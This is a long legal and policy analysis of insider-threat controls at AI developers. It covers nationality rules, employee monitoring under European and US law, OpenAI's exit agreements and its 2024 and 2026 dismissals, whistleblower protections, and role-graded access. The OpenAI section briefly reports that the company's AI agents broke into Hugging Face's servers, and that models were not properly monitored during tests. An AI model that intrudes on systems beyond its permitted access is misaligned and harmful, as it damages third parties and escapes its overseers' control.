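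The theft of one leading model by a hostile state might do more harm than excluding 298 people, as a defender of the rule could argue. But harm on that scale is a reason to guard the weights against everyone, and a nationality rule doesn't depend on what a person can access. It would exclude a foreign recruiter who never opens a technical file but would not stop an American engineer from copying the weights. If only 50 people can access the weights, a developer can review each person's actual foreign ties. An employer that adopted a nationality rule on its own initiative would also risk breaking discrimination law.

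### Talent lost against thefts prevented

Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure cited by Just Security. A citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, because the figure includes naturalised citizens, green card holders and Americans who studied abroad. But it shows how much the field depends on people who could have worked elsewhere. Just Security also cites an estimate that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

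Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that talent is "one of our most important advantages" and that immigration restrictions could make it harder to recruit, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. Companies that want to hire abroad have an interest in making this claim. The filing does not give the number of staff at risk from visa measures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

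Driving researchers away can also give other countries the knowledge that a restriction was meant to protect. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme. An AI researcher who leaves today takes years of experience with training runs, and export rules cannot remove that knowledge.

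A nationality rule would be worth having if it prevented more harm from theft than it caused by driving away research. Nobody has measured how many thefts such a rule prevents, how theft rates differ by nationality among staff with the same access, how many AI researchers would leave because of it, or what their lost work would be worth. Developers know how many foreign persons they employ and what those employees can access, but they haven't published this information.

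## Bărbulescu v. Romania: legal limits on watching staff

A developer that monitors everyone with the same access avoids singling out one nationality, but in Europe it can still break the law if it monitors them too closely. In the leading case, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, was dismissed after writing to his fiancée from work. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 11 votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy when they upheld the dismissal. The ruling set out what national courts should weigh when an employer monitors messages. The court's 46 member states include the UK, France and Switzerland.

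### Forty-five pages of messages

Bărbulescu worked for a private company in Bucharest and, at its request, opened a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed partly for private use of the internet, telephone and photocopier. The notice added, "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!"

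The company recorded his messages in real time from 5 to 13 July. He signed the notice sometime between 3 and 13 July, possibly after the recording began. At 4.30 p.m. on 13 July, the company gave him charts showing that he used the internet more than his colleagues, and asked why. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later, the company produced a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

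A Bucharest court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that employers need to monitor staff because they might damage computer systems, break the law online or disclose trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights called these reasons "theoretical", since nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of those risks. A general fear of theft probably won't justify reading one engineer's private messages, even though an AI developer has much better evidence than a sales office that its secrets are at risk.

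Bărbulescu brought his case against Romania rather than his employer because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, which must protect people from private employers. The six dissenting judges objected that the majority had looked only at the employment courts, although Romanian law offered Bărbulescu other remedies. He received €1,365 for his legal costs but no compensation for losing his job.

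### What a court has to weigh

Staff should normally know in advance that monitoring may happen and what kind it will be. Neither a ban on private use nor a vague threat to punish misconduct tells them that. A developer that records the text of questions to an internal AI tool should say so, because staff could take "we log activity for security" to mean that it records only the time and the account name.

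The extent of the monitoring matters too. The court distinguished between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content. Recording that an engineer sent 40 emails to a private address is less intrusive than reading them. Judges should also ask whether the employer monitored all messages or only some, for how long, and how many people saw the results.

An employer needs a legitimate reason to monitor staff messages, and a weightier one to read their content. It must also consider less intrusive means. Bărbulescu's employer wanted to know whether he was writing to customers, and it might have learned this from the names of the accounts he wrote to. The Romanian courts never examined whether a check like this would have been enough.

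Courts also consider the consequences for the employee, with dismissal being the most serious penalty an employer can impose, and whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose. There must be safeguards, above all a rule that the employer cannot open messages unless it has warned staff that it might. An employee must also be able to ask a court to review the monitoring afterwards.

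### Hidden cameras at the tills

Advance notice would defeat some investigations. *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*, a 2019 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a Spanish supermarket that was losing stock worth up to about €25,000 a month in 2009. Its manager installed visible and hidden cameras but told staff only about the visible ones. The hidden cameras filmed the tills for ten days. The supermarket dismissed 14 employees, and five of them brought the case against Spain.

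The employees lost by 14 votes to three. The court accepted that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, together with losses on that scale, could justify secret filming, though the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough. Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy* (2019) points out that the employees had also not used the remedies that Spanish data-protection law gave them. The Spanish law firm Garrigues concluded that prior notice is still the general rule but has exceptions.

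If OpenAI had found the hidden recorder in a London conference room, it would have had good grounds to install a temporary hidden camera there. Under *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), senior managers must authorise such a camera, there must be grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and telling staff must be likely to undermine the investigation. The company should film for the shortest time possible and destroy any irrelevant footage unless it shows something no employer could reasonably ignore.

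A permanent hidden camera installed in case somebody plants a recorder would fail these conditions. A visible camera outside the door is easier to justify. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer investigating thefts from a changing room films the door from outside and puts up signs.

### A legal basis, an assessment and a consultation

The human-rights factors leave judges a lot of discretion. Data-protection law turns them into tasks that a developer has to complete before it starts monitoring staff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers an office in Paris, and a UK version with largely the same rules covers one in London. Switzerland has its own law.

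Under both versions of the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for monitoring. Staff consent is rarely enough, because people who depend on an employer for their pay can't easily refuse. The usual alternative is "legitimate interests", which the ICO breaks into three questions: whether the company has a legitimate purpose, whether the monitoring is necessary for it, and whether the employee's interests outweigh it. Under the GDPR's preamble, monitoring for network security counts as a legitimate interest as far as it is strictly necessary and proportionate. An employee can object for reasons particular to their situation, and the company must then stop or show compelling grounds to continue.

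The company must also write a data protection impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to put people at high risk. The ICO gives keystroke monitoring as an example. The assessment should describe the purpose, the data, the risks and the less intrusive options. If the company can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

A company that has declared one purpose for monitoring can't freely switch to another. In the ICO's example, an employer that collects office network data to see how many desks it needs should not reuse the data to judge performance without a new justification. A developer that logs file access to catch thieves would face the same problem if it used the log to rank engineers by output or to identify a whistleblower.

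The powers of staff representatives vary by country. A French company with 50 or more employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces staff monitoring, but does not need the council's agreement. A German company needs its works council's agreement to introduce technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. UK law has no general equivalent, though the ICO tells employers to seek the views of staff or their unions and to record their reasons if they don't.

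A Swiss labour ordinance forbids systems meant to monitor how staff behave at work. It allows systems needed for other reasons, such as security, if their design protects employees' health and freedom of movement. Swiss data-protection law also requires an impact assessment where the risk is high. A developer in Zurich should therefore be able to log access to its model weights, but not to measure how long each engineer spends away from the keyboard.

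### Amazon's 31 days

Amazon's French warehouse arm measured pauses using workers' handheld scanners, and in December 2023 the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, fined it €32 million. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL says it objected to three indicators. One flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the other two tracked interruptions in scanning. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough to plan work and assess staff.

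France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025. It found all three indicators lawful, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of European administrative courts. The trade publication PPC Land explains that the court saw the 1.25-second indicator as a way to catch storage errors, not to make people work at a certain speed. The court accepted the main idle-time indicator because the indicator appeared only after ten minutes without a scan. But Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, and the court called this serious negligence.

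The appeal decision leaves employers more room to monitor work closely than the original fine suggested. It also means that retention periods have to be set separately for each kind of data. An AI developer needs to keep security logs for much longer than 31 days, even if that is too long to keep data on a worker's scanning speed. The French regulator's 2021 recommendation suggests keeping such logs for six months to a year.

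Even that may be too short. When Google searched Linwei Ding's network history, most of his uploads were between eight and 19 months old. Google would have found none of those uploads in six months of logs, and only about the last four months of them in a year of logs.

A developer could argue that this justifies keeping records of access to its most valuable files for two years. The GDPR sets no fixed limit, and the ICO asks only that a company can justify the period it chooses. The argument is much weaker for records of every website that staff visit. A company could also delete the content early and keep only the account, file name, time and size of each transfer, which would have been enough to reveal Ding's pattern.

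### The AI Act at work

Software that scores employees may also come under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes typing rhythm but not the words typed. A developer in Paris therefore can't use software that infers an engineer's resentment from how hard or fast she types. Software that looks for resentment in the wording of her messages falls outside the ban, but the company would still have to justify reading their content under the GDPR.

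The Act also classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Employers that use such systems must tell the affected staff and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

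It is unclear whether the high-risk rules cover all insider-threat software. A filter that blocks confidential files from leaving the network checks files rather than behaviour, so the rules probably don't cover it. A system like Google's, which scores how unusual each person's file access is, comes closer to evaluating behaviour. A developer could reasonably treat such a system as high-risk, since telling staff and having a person review the alerts are good practice anyway.

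Under the GDPR, an employer generally can't let software alone decide to dismiss someone. The UK relaxed its version of that rule in 2025, but an employee there can still demand that a person review the decision.

### What US law asks instead

In the United States, employers generally only have to tell staff that they are being monitored, and many states don't require even this notice. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar at Yale, told Reuters that federal law places essentially no limit on workplace surveillance (cited in Aesop Academy, 2026).

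The one US federal limit is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which forbids intercepting other people's communications. It contains the current Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan. Employers can easily comply, because an interception is lawful if one party to the communication consents, and employees usually consent by signing a computer-use policy. US employers rarely have trouble getting this consent because employees are in a weak position to refuse, which is also why European law gives employees' consent less weight.

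The Act also exempts equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work. This exemption has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), decided under an earlier version of the law, a supervisor had listened to a saleswoman tell a friend about a job interview elsewhere. A federal appeals court held that an employer may listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it is personal. A separate exception for stored messages lets an email provider read what is on its own servers, but it doesn't let an employer log in to someone's private account.

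Some US states require employers to tell staff about monitoring. Since May 2022, New York employers that monitor email, internet use or phone calls have had to notify new hires in writing, get an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. None of the three states requires employers to show that they need the monitoring.

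California law comes closest to Europe's. The right to privacy in the state's constitution binds private employers, and in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) its Supreme Court weighed the use of a hidden camera much as the Strasbourg judges did in the Spanish case. A children's home had hidden the camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography on a computer at night. The court found that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the office, but they lost because the employer had a specific reason, switched the camera on only after hours and never filmed them.

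The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees and applicants at larger companies since January 2023. The employer must tell them what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. They can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions, including for security. Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, a test similar to the European one. But employees can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, so nearly all enforcement depends on the state.

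California's rules on automated decisions took effect in 2026, and employers must comply with the main part by 1 January 2027. An employer that lets software replace human judgement in hiring, promotion or dismissal must explain this beforehand and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. An alert that an investigator properly examines before anyone acts on it should fall outside those rules. Employers must also assess the risks of software that infers traits such as reliability from systematic observation of staff. For systems already in use, the assessment is due by the end of 2027.

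### Every query or every keystroke

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, 200 of whom can use an unreleased model. The developer wants to record every query they send and every answer they get, because someone could use a long series of queries to train a copy of the model or to describe its abilities to a competitor. File logs would not show either activity.

Such logging can be lawful in London, Paris and Zurich because its purpose is specific, it covers only people with access to the secret, and there is no obvious way to see what someone extracted from a model without recording it. The company should tell users on the login screen that it stores the text. Software can check the volume and pattern of queries, so that a small security team opens the text only after an alert. Staff also need another AI tool, without this logging, for questions about a payslip or an illness. The company would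 write an impact assessment, consult its works council in Paris and set a date for deletion. Without these steps, and especially if managers could browse the log, the logging would be much harder to defend.

In the United States, the same log is lawful with almost no conditions. The employee is writing to the company's own system, so the company is arguably a party to the exchange. In New York the company should give written notice, and in California it should state what information it collects and how long it keeps that information.

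Routinely recording every keystroke of all 3,000 of the developer's staff would almost certainly be unlawful in Europe. It would capture passwords, deleted drafts and messages to doctors or union representatives, mostly from people who never work with the model. Logs of file access and outgoing transfers are better for detecting theft, since a thief can copy a great deal with very few keystrokes. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer couldn't rely on keylogger evidence to dismiss a web developer, because it had installed the software without a concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach. With such a suspicion, a short recording on one person's machine might be defensible.

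US federal law would allow the company to record everyone's keystrokes if they had agreed to its policy, and New York would require only the notice. The outcome is less certain in California, where the state could argue that recording everyone's typing is neither necessary nor proportionate, and the company would risk breaking a state law that requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

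Meta has tried something similar, though to train AI models rather than to detect theft. In April 2026 it told US staff that it would record their keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots. Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, noted that EU privacy law does not permit this and that Meta left out its European staff. But US employees' screens also show what colleagues elsewhere have written, and The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reported that the tool was capturing emails and chats with Europeans.

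More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company suspended the programme in June after sensitive data was left exposed. An engineer had found that people across the company could open what the tool had collected, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September.

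An AI developer would have even more to lose from such a leak. A record of everything its researchers type would contain their passwords, code and unpublished methods, so a thief could copy many of the company's algorithmic secrets from one place.

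## OpenAI's exit agreements: leak investigations and the right to report

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The terms went well beyond protecting trade secrets. Whistleblowers later told a federal regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting wrongdoing to the government. Leak investigations can also discourage such reports. OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024 and three more after a leak investigation in 2026, and four of the five have publicly disputed its account.

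### Equity for silence

Much of an AI researcher's pay is equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes theirs) over several years. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April without signing, said his stake had made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

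Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. OpenAI could also exclude people from the sales where they could sell their equity for cash, so the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

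On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep its confidential information secret.

In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports, and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC announced no enforcement action over the complaint in the following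 year.

### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the dismissals, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner had clashed with OpenAI over security. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of the company's AI designs from an internal forum, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police. Aschenbrenner then warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He considered his dismissal political, but OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to it.

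He acknowledged sharing a document with three outside researchers but called it a harmless brainstorming paper, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI therefore had something to investigate, though outsiders cannot judge whether the paper contained anything secret. OpenAI's later security overhaul supports his warning.

### Personal phones and disappearing messages

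The 2026 investigation reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Its design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

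*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. This is weak evidence of a leak. People who discuss sensitive work may use the setting as an ordinary precaution, and once the messages are gone, they can't show whether anyone leaked.

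California bars employers from asking for employees' personal messages except to investigate misconduct. OpenAI's request was probably lawful if it reasonably believed the chats were relevant to such an investigation, but it could use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Eight days later it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of violations but did not disclose specific reasons.

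The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own accounts in posts and in an open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source for the Astra article, which they say damaged their work.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
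- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

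If Wang's account is right, OpenAI dismissed her over a permission that its staff had failed to withdraw, a common way for least-privilege controls to fail. The other two cases depend on what the rules were. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the rules on outside contacts that applied in September, which should not reveal any trade secrets.

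Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, their letter says two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

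### What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers claims under both state and federal trade secret law. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade secret case.

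However, the immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, and many dangerous things a developer might do with an AI model are legal. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or private safety groups, and it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone.

SEC rules prohibit anyone from obstructing reports of possible securities violations to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rules also cover private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees waive whistleblower rewards. An AI developer that lied to investors about a safety test might be committing securities fraud, but an unsafe model is not in itself a securities violation.

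The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, unionized or not, when they discuss pay, hours and working conditions with each other. It excludes supervisors and managers. A researcher can tell colleagues what she earns or complain that release deadlines keep the safety team working every weekend, but the Act doesn't protect her if she reveals a training method. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer broke the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad bans on criticism and disclosure. OpenAI's lifelong ban would have been hard to defend under that ruling, at least for non-supervisory staff, though the board's position on such clauses tends to change with its membership.

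### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees who report certain dangers even if the company has broken no law. The rules apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have this protection. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more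 than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident with certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. They must update the person who made a report every month and inform directors and officers of reports at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

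Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains data centres and finds an alarming test result is probably not covered. Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs that were covered, and SB 53 could protect a warning they gave to a manager. But it would not protect messages to Greenblatt or METR, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in.

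### Federal and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but neither chamber had voted on it by the end of that year. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report to managers, regulators or Congress. It would cover reports of a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or of a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was about security lapses of that kind.

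European staff have broader protection. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees, whatever their role. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months. Workers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. Someone who reports under the directive is generally not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

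### One report, one alert

Suppose a researcher at a large San Francisco developer assesses catastrophic risks. An internal report finds that a new model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, but the company has publicly said that its tests found no such capability. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she has good reason to suspect a violation. She copies the 30-page report to a private account and sends it to the attorney general the next morning.

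The company's software raises an alert because a confidential file has gone to a personal account. Google received much the same alert about Linwei Ding. The log would look the same if she were a thief. Her legal position depends mostly on the recipient:

| Recipient | Immune from trade secret claims? | Protected from retaliation under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or federal authority | Yes | Yes |
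| Her lawyer, to report the violation | Yes | Not listed |
| Her manager | Not needed | Yes |
| METR or another outside group | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

The company can still investigate the alert and ask her about it. She may also have to prove her purpose. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the federal immunity, but a Massachusetts court refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it did not yet have evidence of what he had taken and why.

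The company might dismiss her and say it did so because she copied the file, not because she reported. Under SB 53, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would be difficult if it had only required a signed statement from other employees who sent themselves a file, as Google did with Ding.

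She could reduce the risk by giving the attorney general the report's title, date and location so that the state can demand a copy. She would then have no file transfer to explain, though this works only if the company keeps the report. The same approach would be even more useful to a chip engineer who found the document. SB 53 probably doesn't cover him, and California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any job, makes an exception for employers that act against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets.

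### When a leaker claims to be a whistleblower

Employers worry that anyone caught leaking can claim to have been raising a safety concern. Ding had an innocent explanation ready when Google questioned him, and a thief at an AI company could easily say the files were for a regulator. An employee who expects to be dismissed could also file a report first, to make the dismissal harder to defend.

Much of this depends legally on who received the information. An engineer who sends a chip design to a competitor does not gain immunity for that disclosure by also sending the design to the attorney general. A company could also more easily prove that a report did not cause a dismissal if it had recorded the employee's misconduct before the employee filed the report.

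Disclosures to the public are harder to judge. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter asking developers not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that these staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. Developers still have a strong objection to public disclosure, because a published training method can't be made secret again, whereas an official can keep a mistaken report confidential. The same risk gives developers a reason to make the other channels work.

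### Safeguards for searching the logs

Investigators should write down the purpose of a search before they open the logs. After the Astra article, a suitable purpose would have been to find out who opened the relevant design documents in the weeks before publication. Searching for everything three outspoken researchers had sent to outsiders would have targeted critics in the hope of finding an offence. If investigators come across a report to a regulator, they should leave it unread and not tell the employee's managers.

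Someone outside the employee's chain of management should approve the search. A manager whom an employee has accused of hiding a test result has an obvious reason to want to know what that employee copied. A company lawyer could approve routine searches, and an independent director could approve those that involve a complaint about executives. Waiting for approval could let a thief get away, so security staff should be able to block a transfer immediately, then ask the same day for permission to search further. The company should also log these searches and have an outsider review a sample of them, since investigators are insiders who could misuse their access too.

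An anonymous channel offers little protection if security staff can read the reports or see who uses it. Even if staff can submit a form on the company's network without giving a name, security staff can check the network log and see that one researcher opened the form two minutes before a report arrived. The developer could have an outside firm run the channel and let staff reach it from their own phones. The developer would also have to keep the reports out of its AI assistant's index and away from any software that records screens or keystrokes. If the channel accepts a document's title instead of a copy, the researcher can report the weapons test without setting off an alert.

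Staff who work with outside evaluators also need written rules, because neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity protects what they tell those evaluators. A developer could name the approved organisations, specify which information they may receive and which messaging apps to use, and appoint someone to answer questions the same day. With such rules, Korbak could have checked a message to METR before sending it, and OpenAI could have identified any rule he broke.

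## Access graded by role: technology control plans and the SL5 Standard

Just Security proposed in July 2026 that AI developers match each check to the harm that a person's access could cause, instead of restricting staff by nationality. The US government already grades its posts by the damage that a disloyal or careless holder could do. At an AI developer, an accountant would face almost no extra questions, while an engineer who can copy the weights of an unreleased model would answer detailed questions about money and foreign ties, regardless of her nationality.

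### What goes into a control plan

The proposal adapts the technology control plan, which chip makers and defence contractors have long used to avoid accidental deemed exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan. An AI developer could fill them in like this:

- Management commitment: a senior executive approves the plan, pays for it and backs the security staff when they refuse someone access. *Implementation Considerations*, State Department guidance on its own arms rules, similarly asks for "empowered and experienced individuals" to run such a programme.
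- Physical security: locked rooms and badge readers keep people away from the machines that hold controlled work.
- Information security: the company decides which accounts can open which files and models, and keeps logs.
- Personnel screening: it checks people before giving them those accounts.
- Training: staff learn, for example, that explaining a controlled chip design over lunch can count as an export.
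- Self-evaluation: the company regularly compares the people who have access with the people it has screened, and looks into any difference.

Information security has to change the most. File logs don't record controlled information that a model produces on request, so Just Security recommends logging what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. These logs also give a company the evidence it needs if it decides to report its own violation. In Europe, the logs would need the legal basis and safeguards that privacy law requires.

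### Three tiers of staff

Under the proposal, most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names searched against government lists, such as sanctions lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would also have their "substantive contacts" with certain countries reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

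The bottom tier requires slightly too much. A developer that asked all its staff about their status for export purposes would repeat part of General Motors' mistake. For most employees, the ordinary work-permission check and a list search are enough.

A bigger difficulty is that Just Security mainly discusses foreign employees, because deemed-export rules apply only to them. If a developer applied the upper tiers only to foreign employees, it would treat them more fairly relative to one another but still wouldn't vet any Americans with access to the weights. The reasoning about harm applies equally to citizens, so the tiers should cover them too.

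Some restrictions by nationality would remain even then. Under its arms rules, the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so those who are not US persons may have to stay off certain weapons tests even if they do well in a review.

### Travel, contacts and money

The middle tier's review comes from section 126.18 of the arms rules. Under that section, set out in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, a foreign company that lawfully holds American arms technology can share it with employees from other countries without asking Washington each time. One way to qualify is to have the employees sign confidentiality agreements and to screen them for substantive contacts with restricted countries. These include:

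- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued allegiance to the country, or other acts that suggest a risk of diversion

Diversion means the technology reaches someone the licence does not cover. The company must keep its screening records for five years. The State Department (2011) also required an "affirmative decision to allow access" when it introduced the rule, so a company can't just wait to see whether a problem turns up.

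The section states that nationality does not in itself prohibit access, but an employee with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries, which include China and Iran, is presumed to be a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. People whose only nationalities are those of NATO or EU members and a few other allies can qualify without a contacts review. Companies may use the review only where domestic law prevents them from using this nationality-based route, as a law against sorting staff by nationality might. The rule AI developers would borrow to avoid nationality tests therefore serves partly as a substitute for such a test.

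Screening by foreign contacts can also produce much the same result as screening by nationality. An engineer from Chengdu might phone her parents every Sunday and fly home each spring. At a foreign company under section 126.18, her regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals would make her a diversion risk. Her colleague from Denver might never have been to China but secretly take money from a Shanghai company for advice. His tie is more worrying, but the review would miss it unless he declared it or someone found the payment. Almost every recent immigrant from a restricted country has contacts like the engineer's, so a developer that counted contacts would flag most of them.

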